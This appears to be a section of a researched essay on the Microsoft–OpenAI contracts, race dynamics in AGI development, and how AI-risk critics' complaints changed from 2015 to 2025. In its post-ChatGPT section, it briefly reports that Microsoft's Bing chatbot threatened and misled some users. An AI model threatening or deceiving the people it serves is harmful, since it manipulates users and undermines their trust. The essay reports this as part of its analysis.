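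This is less subtle than what Goertzel described, because a revenue target is one large, visible choice and the funder reportedly named the figure. But Murati was relaying Altman's account of what Microsoft had said, and Altman could have exaggerated to motivate his staff. Any investor with $10 billion to spend would probably also have asked for something similar. If so, the problem was more OpenAI's need for so much money than Microsoft's particular wishes.

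### The later contracts

Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, but the companies did not disclose this until January 2023, when they announced the $10 billion deal. Until then, outsiders judging how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft knew only about the first $1 billion.

Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. In April 2022 Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft ended up as the bigger company. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. This dependence explains why Microsoft cared so much about know-how and embedded staff.

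Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, so OpenAI could not complete it, or secure SoftBank's funding, without Microsoft's consent. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* says this gave Microsoft significant leverage over the terms. In October 2025, Microsoft agreed to the conversion and signed a new contract with OpenAI, which the companies revised in April 2026.

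| | First terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Microsoft only | Other suppliers allowed. OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, but they normally appear on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Technology short of AGI | Models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI | The same end date, but no longer exclusive |
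| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to checking by an independent panel | No longer affects what OpenAI pays Microsoft |

The independent panel dealt with an old objection, because OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of whether AGI had arrived, a question in which it had a large interest. But the companies also made that question much less important. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), a finding that AGI had arrived would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would last until 2030 at the latest. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models, including any AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would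 have to stay under a size limit set far above the largest systems of the time.

OpenAI got some independence in return. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts, and six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. In early 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute this arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

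The April 2026 revision removed most of the remaining conflict. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling them (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but only through 2030 and up to a cap that The Information put at $38 billion.

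OpenAI (2026) wrote that these payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and GeekWire also reported that the companies had removed it. Two months earlier, the companies had jointly stated that their definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

Microsoft has less power over OpenAI's business than it had in 2023, because OpenAI can now buy computing from Microsoft's competitors and sell through them. But Microsoft has a stronger claim to AGI, which the 2019 terms were supposed to keep from it. If OpenAI builds AGI before the end of 2032, Microsoft will have a licence to use it, and the nonprofit's board can no longer end that licence by declaring that AGI has arrived.

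## How investor money affects the race to build AGI

Microsoft's billion dollars may also have changed how OpenAI's competitors behaved. Some AI-risk critics argue that capital buys computing power, which produces larger models with striking results. In their account, rivals who see those results spend more, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Ben Hoffman's 2017 race argument relied only on rivalry, since OpenAI had no investors then. The argument about investors depends on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

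| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Investment bought computing power | OpenAI could not have paid for the same computers with donations |
| Computing power produced striking results | The results came mainly from size, not from an idea that a small laboratory could have used |
| The results made rivals spend more | Rivals changed their plans because of OpenAI and not for reasons of their own |
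| Developers did less safety work | Tests or reviews were shorter than they would otherwise have been |

Fairly good evidence links computing power to results in the case of GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on the supercomputer it had built with Microsoft, and GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2. According to Vanian, Altman stressed that Microsoft's money was cash and not just credit for cloud computing, so OpenAI could spend some of it on staff. But training GPT-3 cost only millions of dollars, and donors had given the nonprofit more than $130 million, so OpenAI could perhaps have trained it as a charity. It almost certainly could not have paid for the models that followed that way.

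It is much harder to show that OpenAI's results made rivals spend more, or that rivals then neglected safety.

### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up in order to win. In their model, each team has some level of capability, between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

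score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that team's safety level matters. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of working as intended and a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

How much safety a team will give up depends on how much it minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

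Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, each team knows both numbers, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.1. The follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of success instead of nothing. So the leader has to cut its own safety until the follower could win only by taking no precautions at all. That happens at 0.3, which is exactly the gap between the two teams. In general:

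leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ e (but never more than 1)

The table applies this formula to four ways of funding the same two teams.

| | Capabilities | Gap | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new investment | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| Investors help the follower almost catch up | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| Investors put the follower well ahead | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
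| Investors back the leader | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

In this example, money raises the risk of disaster when it narrows the capability gap between the top two teams. Adding a third team usually raises the risk too. If capabilities are random, μ and e are both 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger. The two-team figure falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, because neither can tell that the other is close behind.

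### What investment might change

Armstrong and colleagues did not model investors, so any application to OpenAI is an inference. Investment could plausibly affect all of the model's main quantities:

- **The gap.** In 2019 OpenAI was probably closer to being the follower, since Google had far more money and computers. That is the case in which the model gives critics the most support.
- **The number of teams.** Investors can pay for new laboratories, as they did for Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, and OpenAI's assist clause might have had a similar effect if Microsoft had not gained a veto over mergers.
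- **Enmity.** Staff and investors who stand to make a fortune from winning have more reason to mind losing. But Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can profit if either succeeds.
- **Information.** A company that sells products and raises money has to show what its models can do, which tells its rivals how close they are.
- **The importance of capability.** A high μ means that skill and resources matter much more than skipping precautions. Doubling μ from 1 to 2 cuts the two-team figure from 67% to about 42%. If nobody can compete without a ten-billion-dollar computer cluster, a poorer rival can't make up the difference by skipping tests, so expensive AI could be safer in this respect.

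Nobody has measured these quantities, and the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that precautions always slow a team down. It is most useful for showing that the effect of more money on danger depends on who gets the money and how far behind they were.

### What OpenAI's researchers wrote in July 2019

In the same month as the Microsoft deal, three OpenAI researchers argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. If one company speeds up by cutting its safety work, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. The companies may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems.

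In their analysis, whether a company takes care depends partly on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on it, that a company gets:

- 10 if both companies are careful
- 8 if it cuts corners and its rival is careful
- 4 if both cut corners
- 0 if it is careful and its rival cuts corners

Being careful is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful. If investors make getting ahead more valuable, so that cutting corners against a careful rival is worth 9.5, that threshold rises to 89%. Cooperation becomes much harder to sustain in this example, even though neither company has become more reckless.

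Askell and colleagues thought that closely matched laboratories would probably find cooperation harder, and they cited the assist clause as one way to avoid a harmful race. They also noted that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If that is true of AI, there is less reason to rush. They described their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios and left open whether a race would make cooperation harder.

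Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies don't all race to the bottom on safety, even though they too gain from reaching the market early. The most plausible answer, they thought, was that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. If so, governments could make racing less dangerous without reducing investment, although the researchers expected AI regulation to be hard to get right.

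### The dispute after GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. That summer, writers on LessWrong argued over whether OpenAI had brought dangerous AI closer or had only done what others were about to do, slightly earlier.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought OpenAI's choice mattered a great deal. OpenAI was betting on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that fairly simple neural networks will develop powerful general abilities if they are large enough. Branwen thought the other big laboratories did not believe this. Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on something so speculative, and DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the parts of the brain one at a time. In Branwen's view, they lacked "the courage of their convictions", though both could easily have afforded to copy GPT-3.

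One critic replied that companies did not need a theory of intelligence to see that bigger models worked better. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft had trained one with 17 billion, apparently to test some software. The critic said such companies would keep scaling up with each new paper and would be at most a few years behind OpenAI.

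Branwen answered in August that a few years was decisive for who reached AGI first, and was a large part of the time many people now expected to have before then. As far as he knew, nobody had announced a new model of the same type even as large as Microsoft's in the 86 days since the GPT-3 paper. He did not count a very large Google model because only part of it was active at a time, though the critic thought it should count for something.

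Other participants thought that scaling early made the world safer because it reduced the "overhang", the stock of affordable computing power not yet used for AI. They argued that if developers leave it unused, someone may later run a better design on enormous computers immediately, and capabilities could jump before anyone is ready. Using it up while models are still fairly weak means later progress has to wait for better chips or bigger budgets, which gives people more warning. One participant compared the unused potential to uranium that was already lying around, which OpenAI was refining in microgram quantities.

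This is a reasonable argument for training GPT-3, which used a very small part of what the world could have spent. But as another participant pointed out, it assumes that scaling will hit diminishing returns before it produces AGI. If scaling produces AGI first, using up the overhang just brings AGI sooner. The argument is also weaker when investors are paying for new data centres and chips, because the stock of computing power then grows as developers use it.

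Events have not clearly proved either side right. In July 2020 one writer predicted that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook. Nine months later nobody had announced anything close, and the writer called their own prediction "shrill". That fits Branwen's view that rivals were reluctant. But about two years after GPT-3, Branwen observed that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved a long way towards scaling. GPT-3 or their own experiments may have persuaded them, and the timing doesn't show which.

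### How Microsoft and Google reacted

Microsoft's 2019 investment was itself partly a result of its rivalry with Google. Six weeks before the deal, in the email *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft. He wrote that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT, Google's language model, even though Google had published the design, and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to "do this".

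The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*), and the public copy omits much of the text. The remaining text is good evidence that striking results make rivals spend more, but most of the results that frightened Microsoft were Google's. Scott also named OpenAI as one of three laboratories whose ambition impressed him, so OpenAI played some part in attracting the money before it had any investors of Microsoft's size.

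The clearest case of a rival reacting to OpenAI came after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Someone in Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that he had not used the phrase himself, but he did not deny that it happened (Fortune, 2023). In a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), six current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster, which might mean sweeping safety concerns aside. Meta employees were circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products more quickly, and Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms.

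Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment to worry about things" that the company could fix later.

This is the best evidence that competition reduced safety work. It is fairly strong because it comes from internal plans and messages written in the months when the pressure was greatest. But the reviews Google wanted to speed up mainly concerned whether products were fair and ethical, while AI-risk critics worry about systems that escape human control. A company could rush a check for offensive answers without neglecting research on control, though a company that shortens one kind of review under pressure may well shorten others.

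Microsoft (2023) announced its next investment in OpenAI, a multibillion-dollar deal, in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. The chatbot's success cannot have been the original reason for the deal, because Altman had been discussing an investment of up to $10 billion with Microsoft before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft said it would spend more on specialised supercomputers to speed up OpenAI's research. The money did buy computing power, as critics say. OpenAI said the investment would also help make AI "increasingly safe", and investment can pay for safety researchers as well as larger models.

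By December 2025 Google and OpenAI had changed places. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" of his own (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He moved resources to improving ChatGPT, postponed other work to make room, including OpenAI's advertising business, and said the company would release a new model the following week. So competition can make a company hurry without safety work being the first thing it gives up, although reports of Altman's memo don't reveal whether testing suffered.

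### Current spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, according to PPC Land. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said this was up from $30 billion and attributed the increase to demand, which Google did not have enough computers to meet. That explanation is plausible, and Google also sells search advertising and cloud computing, so OpenAI can't be responsible for all of the increase. But ChatGPT created much of the public demand for chatbots, which makes it hard to separate Google's response to customers from its response to OpenAI.

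The shortage of chips may also keep the leading laboratories close together. Pichai thought scarce memory and other components limited how far ahead any one of them could get. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he described two or three laboratories at the frontier "pushing each other pretty vigorously". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a small gap between the leaders is the most dangerous situation. So even an enormous increase in spending might not give any laboratory enough of a lead to slow down.

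Alphabet can pay for much of its spending out of its own profits, whereas OpenAI depends on outside investors. Goldman reported that in late 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. A limit on outside investment would therefore have slowed OpenAI much more than Alphabet.

### Whether others would have scaled anyway

The main objection to the critics' argument is that Google would have built large language models without OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models. In 2019, months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, they trained a model about eight times its size. By 2022 Google had LaMDA, a chatbot so convincing that one of the company's engineers thought it was sentient. Google unveiled a restricted version that May, six months before ChatGPT came out.

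Pichai has said that the full version he saw was too toxic to release. In 2025 he said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and on Cheeky Pint he suggested about nine months, which taken literally would have meant August 2023. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, so on that estimate ChatGPT sped up the launch by about five months. Pichai has an interest in claiming that Google was nearly ready, so the true figure could be much larger.

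These estimates cover only the chatbot. Without GPT-3 in 2020, Google might have trained large models later or put less money into them, so LaMDA might not have been ready in 2022 either. In total, OpenAI probably sped up the race by a few years if Branwen was right about how little the other laboratories believed in scaling, and by less if his critic was right.

Whether the investment sped up AI development also depends on what OpenAI's researchers would have done without it. Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two of the strongest believers in scaling, had both worked at Google before OpenAI existed. If OpenAI had refused investment and stayed small, they might have returned and argued for scaling at a company that already had the computers. In that case, Microsoft's $1 billion would have changed who built the large models and under what rules, but not necessarily how soon they were built.

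## How critics' complaints changed after 2019

If the events of 2019 changed what AI-risk critics complained about, the change should appear in their writing from that year. Before March they would have blamed OpenAI for sharing too much, and afterwards for serving investors or for racing, with some citing the restructuring or the Microsoft deal as their reason. Statements dated from the time are better evidence than later memories, because by 2023 people had many new reasons to distrust OpenAI's investors and could easily have come to believe they had always distrusted them.

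### Who objected in March 2019

The day after OpenAI announced its limited partnership, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, about people's reactions. He didn't share it widely because the subject was touchy and "lots of people were yelling". He published it, with some edits, only after the Microsoft deal.

Irpan described one camp that felt betrayed. These people had valued OpenAI as a nonprofit free of the incentives that companies face, and now there was one fewer such organization. They wanted to know what would prevent a further slide towards profit. They asked whether the cap could rise from 100 times to 1,000 times, and whether the directors who held stakes could use their wealth to take over the board's decisions.

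The other camp thought the change made sense. Its members generally believed that AGI was a serious possibility in the near term (Irpan meant at least a 5% chance). They saw the for-profit company as a necessary evil because they thought that without the money, OpenAI would have no credible chance of building AGI and no say in government policy about it. Irpan added that people's opinions on this argument correlated strongly with how much they thought anyone should care about AI safety.

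How people read the announcement depended on whether they believed AGI was near. Someone who thought AGI might arrive within ten years and would need enormous computers would conclude that a responsible laboratory had to raise billions, while someone who gave AGI no chance in the next fifty years would suspect an excuse to raise money for expenses. Irpan thought OpenAI's defenders were wasting their time writing posts to explain its reasoning, because the detractors already understood the reasoning but didn't think OpenAI believed it.

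Irpan's account is close to the opposite of the turning-point claim. He wrote that the complaint about profit came mostly from people who doubted that AGI was near, while those who took it seriously tended to approve. This was one person's impression after one day, and he allowed for exceptions. But he had no obvious reason to flatter the AI-risk side, since he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10% and most AI safety research didn't feel worthwhile to him.

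Irpan was mildly in favour. He trusted a company that already had an AGI safety team to be a good player, and he thought a for-profit company could still care about existential threats, since "You can't make money if you're dead". When he published the piece, he added a note conceding that coordination gets much harder once profits are involved, which is the racing argument.

### Complaints from outside the AI-risk group

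The harshest public criticism in 2019 came from people who weren't worried about an AI catastrophe, or at least weren't writing about one. Ruth McCambridge, in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), called the capped-profit company a "chimerical entity". She noted that some directors of the charity could hold a financial interest in it, and suggested calling this "partial inurement". Inurement means insiders privately benefiting from a charity's income, which American tax law forbids. Her complaint was about charities keeping their word, and would presumably have applied to charities outside AI too.

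Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, thought OpenAI had been wrong from the start, not just since 2019. He told Kahn that anyone who believed Musk and Altman had formed the nonprofit for the good of mankind was fooling themselves. He was also puzzled about what Microsoft wanted, since it already had one of the most respected private research institutions in the world.

Other machine-learning researchers were angrier about the Microsoft deal than about AGI. The Next Web's *The AI community's reaction to Microsoft's $1bn investment in OpenAI is priceless* collects some of their posts. Stephen Merity accused OpenAI of trading on goodwill as a nonprofit while quietly handing out equity for years, and of planning to license closed technology through a third party. François Chollet, who worked at Google, mocked its "cult-like" publicity about capturing all the future value in the universe. Fortune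 (2019) called the deal "an about-face of sorts" because some people in AI had seen OpenAI as a counterbalance to the big technology companies.

Merity and Chollet objected to broken promises and hype, and Chollet's joke only works if talk of AGI is silly. Because their complaints are about commercial capture and date from the relevant month, someone reading them years later could easily mistake them for the views of AI-risk critics.

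### How little AI-risk writers published

On 12 March 2019, a reader posted a link to the OpenAI LP announcement on LessWrong, the main forum for people worried about AI risk. It got 13 points and no comments. Other posts from that week drew dozens of comments each, including one on privacy by the blogger Zvi. Ben Hoffman, who had written the fiercest attack on OpenAI two years earlier, posted about blackmail that week.

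July was much the same. In the three days after the Microsoft announcement, nobody published a LessWrong post with OpenAI or Microsoft in the title, though a user had posted Musk's presentation about his company Neuralink on 19 July. People may have discussed the deal in comments, on Twitter or in private.

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, reported the deal without criticizing it. The item in its *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) consists of the amount, a sentence from Microsoft's press release, and a mention of OpenAI's new paper on cooperation. When OpenAI published its Charter the year before, MIRI had highlighted the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have commented publicly on either 2019 event at the time.

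That December, a long annual review of AI safety organisations, written for donors, mentioned OpenAI's "unusual corporate structure" and Microsoft's $1 billion investment. The reviewer concluded only that OpenAI had little need of small donations and could be an excellent place to work. The 2020 edition repeated these sentences almost word for word. In it, the reviewer also doubted that the Windfall Clause would do much to reduce existential risk, and preferred ideas such as encouraging AI companies to consolidate. So the reviewer thought the number of competitors mattered, but didn't criticise OpenAI for its fundraising.

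Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* is weaker evidence either way. Shah, who ran a widely read newsletter on alignment research, set out to cover work with some conceptual insight into alignment, so a change in a company's legal form would not have belonged in the review.

The clearest complaint about capture from this community in 2019 is a comment on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of the research on AI risk. On the day of the Microsoft deal, EdoArad (2019) linked to the news in *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI*, and two people replied. One guessed that Microsoft would get much of its money back in cloud purchases, and thought OpenAI was "trying to give the appearance" that the nonprofit's board still mattered most. The other, writing within a day of the deal, worried that OpenAI would put fewer resources into safety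 and more into commercial products, which is the complaint that the turning-point claim predicts. But this commenter also thought the shift would be fair, and probably correct, for a company with shareholders.

The general quiet has at least three possible explanations. AI-risk writers may have approved, as Irpan's account suggests. They may have thought it unimportant, which would fit a link with no comments. Or they may have disapproved but not said so publicly. Many of them had friends at OpenAI, and Karnofsky, whose organisation funded much of the field, sat on its board. In 2020 a former MIRI employee wrote that people avoided debating OpenAI in public because those who knew most were close to it and chose their words carefully, and because a critic who wanted to change its behaviour might do better by persuading it privately.

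Tact can't fully explain this, though, because people had been willing to ask awkward questions. In February 2019, a month before the restructuring, 80,000 Hours recorded the podcast episode *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, in which three of OpenAI's own policy staff discussed how OpenAI could make things worse. The recording took place on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2.

### Hao's investigation and Musk's reply

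In a long investigation published in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, Karen Hao reported that competitiveness and a growing need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. She treated OpenAI's secrecy as a result of commercial pressure.

Musk responded on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open" and that he had little confidence in Dario Amodei, then its research director, on safety. Alexander had argued in 2015 that openness could get everyone killed, but Musk, who had been among the most vocal about the danger of AI, was now asking for more openness.

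Critics made two opposite complaints about OpenAI's openness. The fear that it would share too much faded, while the objection that it shared too little grew as the company sold more. It is therefore misleading to say that critics moved on from openness, and a count of articles criticising OpenAI over it might show no decline.

Musk is also the clearest example of a critic whose complaint changed. In February 2020 he asked for more openness, and in September he wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. But he was reacting to the exclusive licence for GPT-3, which came over a year after Microsoft's investment. He had also been warning people privately about money since 2015, so the change was partly in what he was willing to say publicly.

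### The LessWrong verdicts of August 2020

The first broad discussion of OpenAI on LessWrong after the restructuring began in August 2020, when a user asked whether its work was increasing existential risk. The user's friends had been raising the question, usually while discussing GPT-3 and OpenAI's investment in making AI more capable. The user had looked for an earlier debate, found only a single post from three years before, and wondered whether the community had failed to discuss the question. If AI-risk critics had turned against OpenAI in 2019, the user would probably have found some sign of it.

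The answers varied a lot:

- The former MIRI employee thought OpenAI had changed for the better. The "Open" in its name no longer fitted, which was good, because it now aimed to spread the benefits of AI widely instead of access to it. A larger share of its technical staff worked on risks than at DeepMind, though a smaller one than at MIRI. People who took safety seriously should consider working there.
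- A second participant saw an obvious reason to expect harm, which was that OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible by a different route from its competitors. But the same person was "quite impressed" by its caution about releasing models and by its becoming a capped-profit company. Both looked like sacrifices of its own short-term interest, and both had substantially improved this participant's opinion.
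- A third argued that OpenAI reduced the risk of misuse. Thanks to OpenAI, a company with capped profits might be first to develop transformative AI, and an ordinary for-profit company would be more likely to abuse that position. On accidents this person was unsure, because OpenAI was speeding everyone up.
- A fourth had become less optimistic for two reasons, the new company and the partnership with Microsoft. With Alphabet owning DeepMind, taking Microsoft's money made OpenAI look less neutral.

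Only the last of these fits the turning-point claim. The second combines the complaint about racing with approval of the structure that critics supposedly turned against. These views are consistent, since someone can like the cap while disliking how fast the company moves. Others in the thread found the safeguards adequate, as seen in the exchange over the board's power.

The participants also spent a surprising amount of effort on the wording of the question. One person voted it down for being leading. Another said it read like asking whether everyone at OpenAI was "a moral monster", and the questioner rewrote the title to presume good intentions. Others objected to the rewrite because they thought people on LessWrong should be able to ask whether an organisation was causing harm without anyone taking it as an accusation. Even a fairly mild public challenge to OpenAI could strike AI-risk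 writers as aggressive in 2020, which gives some support to the idea that critics stayed silent in 2019 out of tact.

After Amodei and his colleagues left at the end of that year, someone returned to the thread and asked under several answers whether the departures had changed anyone's mind. Nobody seems to have replied.

### After ChatGPT

The racing complaint reached a much larger public in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The governance newsletter *Navigating AI Risks* listed avoiding a race to the bottom first among the reasons for a pause. But the letter addressed every laboratory training very large models, regardless of ownership.

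AI-risk writers also began to examine the Microsoft contract closely. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* said that OpenAI apparently had to share its models with Microsoft until OpenAI reached AGI. The post argued that a model could cause a catastrophe well before then, and that if Microsoft was worse on safety, OpenAI's caution about deployment mostly didn't matter, because Microsoft could deploy the same model.

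This concern became less hypothetical when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and misled some users. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against launching it so early. Nothing would stop Microsoft from taking a later model and again launching it against OpenAI's advice.

This complaint is much more specific than the worry on the effective altruism forum in 2019, but critics could hardly have made it then. In July 2019, Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI could refuse any licence. The later post was about an apparent duty to share models, under an arrangement whose details it described as opaque. It is therefore better evidence of alarm about Microsoft's position in 2023 than of a delayed reaction to the 2019 deal.

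### The same writers over time

Comparing different critics in different years can give a false impression of change, but Scott Alexander wrote about OpenAI in both 2015 and 2025. In 2015 he attacked its openness and was fairly relaxed about corporate power. In a March 2025 post about the plan to buy out the nonprofit, read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), he opened with the company's structure. He explained that the cap was meant to ensure that most of the gains from a "Singularity", his word for an explosive leap in AI, would go to humanity rather than investors.

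His account of OpenAI's history had also changed. The 2015 essay treated OpenAI as a misguided attempt to give AI to everybody. By 2025 he described it as an attempt to keep AGI away from Google or any other corporate sponsor. He said it failed because scaling cost more than idealists could donate. He called DeepMind, which had sold itself to Google, "the first victim" of the same problem.

Alexander's criticism clearly moved from openness to governance, but the two pieces don't show when he changed his mind, or whether he did. They are nearly ten years apart, and the second responds to a plan that OpenAI announced in late 2024. He may have changed his mind in 2019 or in 2023, or he may just have been writing about the news. He could also hold both views without contradiction, since someone can oppose publishing dangerous designs and also oppose letting shareholders own the result.

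After Hoffman had lost interest in his 2017 complaint, a forum post revived his point about the personal ties behind Open Philanthropy's grant. The poster called for outsiders to re-examine every major decision in which Karnofsky and Christiano had played a part, and argued that nobody should trust altruistic commitments when breaking them would be very lucrative. Hoffman had made a similar argument about private assurances, but he had not cited money as a motive for breaking them.

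Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for the grant, answered a similar challenge. After rereading some messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner without the grant and created its for-profit company before 2019. That is plausible, given how large the grant was relative to OpenAI's other donations, but it doesn't address Hoffman's main worry, which was the endorsement.

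### When the complaints changed

The table lists the main statements by date. "Governance" covers complaints about who legally controls the company and who is entitled to its profits.

| Date | Who | Complaint | AI-risk critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Alexander | Openness (too much), racing | Yes |
| April 2017 | Hoffman | Racing, openness (too much) | Yes |
| March 2019 | Nonprofit Quarterly | Governance | No |
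| July 2019 | Recht, Merity, Chollet | Hype, broken promises, capture | No |
| July 2019 | Goertzel | Capture | No |
| July 2019 | A commenter replying to EdoArad | Capture | Probably |
| February 2020 | Musk | Openness (too little) | Yes, and a co-founder |
| August 2020 | LessWrong participants | Mostly racing, one on capture | Yes |
| September 2020 | Musk | Capture | Yes, and a co-founder |
| March 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | Racing | Many of them |
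| 2023 or later | *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* | Capture | Yes |
| March 2025 | Alexander | Governance | Yes |
| 2025 | Center for AI Safety | Governance | Yes |
| October 2025 | Garrison | Governance | Yes |

The strongest evidence that the 2019 deal changed critics' complaints comes from inside OpenAI. Because of the deal, people worried about AI risk began complaining about a commercial partner: Amodei objected to the merger veto, and safety staff feared the access Microsoft would have. But the public learned of these complaints only years later, so they can't have changed what critics outside the company were writing at the time.

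GPT-3 better explains the racing complaint. The person who started the 2020 thread cited it as the reason for posting, and it prompted the argument over whether anyone else would have scaled up so soon. But it mostly revived the complaint, which Hoffman had set out in full three years earlier. ChatGPT then turned a dispute among a few hundred forum users into a public campaign.

The departures to Anthropic are harder to fit into this account. They should have alarmed people more than any press release, because the staff who left had been one of the main reasons to trust OpenAI. Yet nobody seems to have answered the question about them on LessWrong, perhaps because people didn't yet know why Amodei had left.

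In 2020, one participant had ranked the board's control first among OpenAI's safeguards, and anyone who had relied on it had to reconsider when the board lost in November 2023. The organised complaints about governance came about a year later, when OpenAI proposed to remove the nonprofit's control altogether. Weiss dates the sharp public criticism to that plan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54* objected that, under the revised plan of May 2025, the nonprofit would control only part of any wealth from AGI and would have indirect influence over development and deployment instead of direct oversight. In October 2025, the journalist Garrison wrote in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025) that regulators had agreed to let OpenAI "kill its profit caps".

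By then, AI-risk critics were defending much of the 2019 arrangement. They wanted to keep the profit caps and leave the nonprofit in charge, as supporters of the arrangement on LessWrong had in 2020.

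## Which warnings about the board and investors came true

Hindsight bias makes the 2019 structure look obviously fragile after the board's defeat in November 2023. People who have learned an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and often misremember what they expected. A critic who felt vaguely uneasy about OpenAI LP in 2019 could sincerely believe, five years later, that they had known the board would lose.

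### A fair test

Memories are therefore poor evidence. A warning should count only if someone published it or wrote it down before November 2023, it named a way the arrangement could fail, and events could have proved it wrong.

General cynicism about profit does poorly on this test. When Ben Recht told Kahn that anyone who trusted Musk's and Altman's motives was fooling themselves, he wasn't predicting anything in particular. If ten laboratories promised to put their mission before profit and seven broke the promise, someone who had called all ten dishonest would be right about seven, but wouldn't have helped anyone identify the other three or foresee what would go wrong at the seven. Musk's 2020 remark that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI is a bit better because it is at least about a specific investor, but it is still hard to say what OpenAI could have done to refute it.

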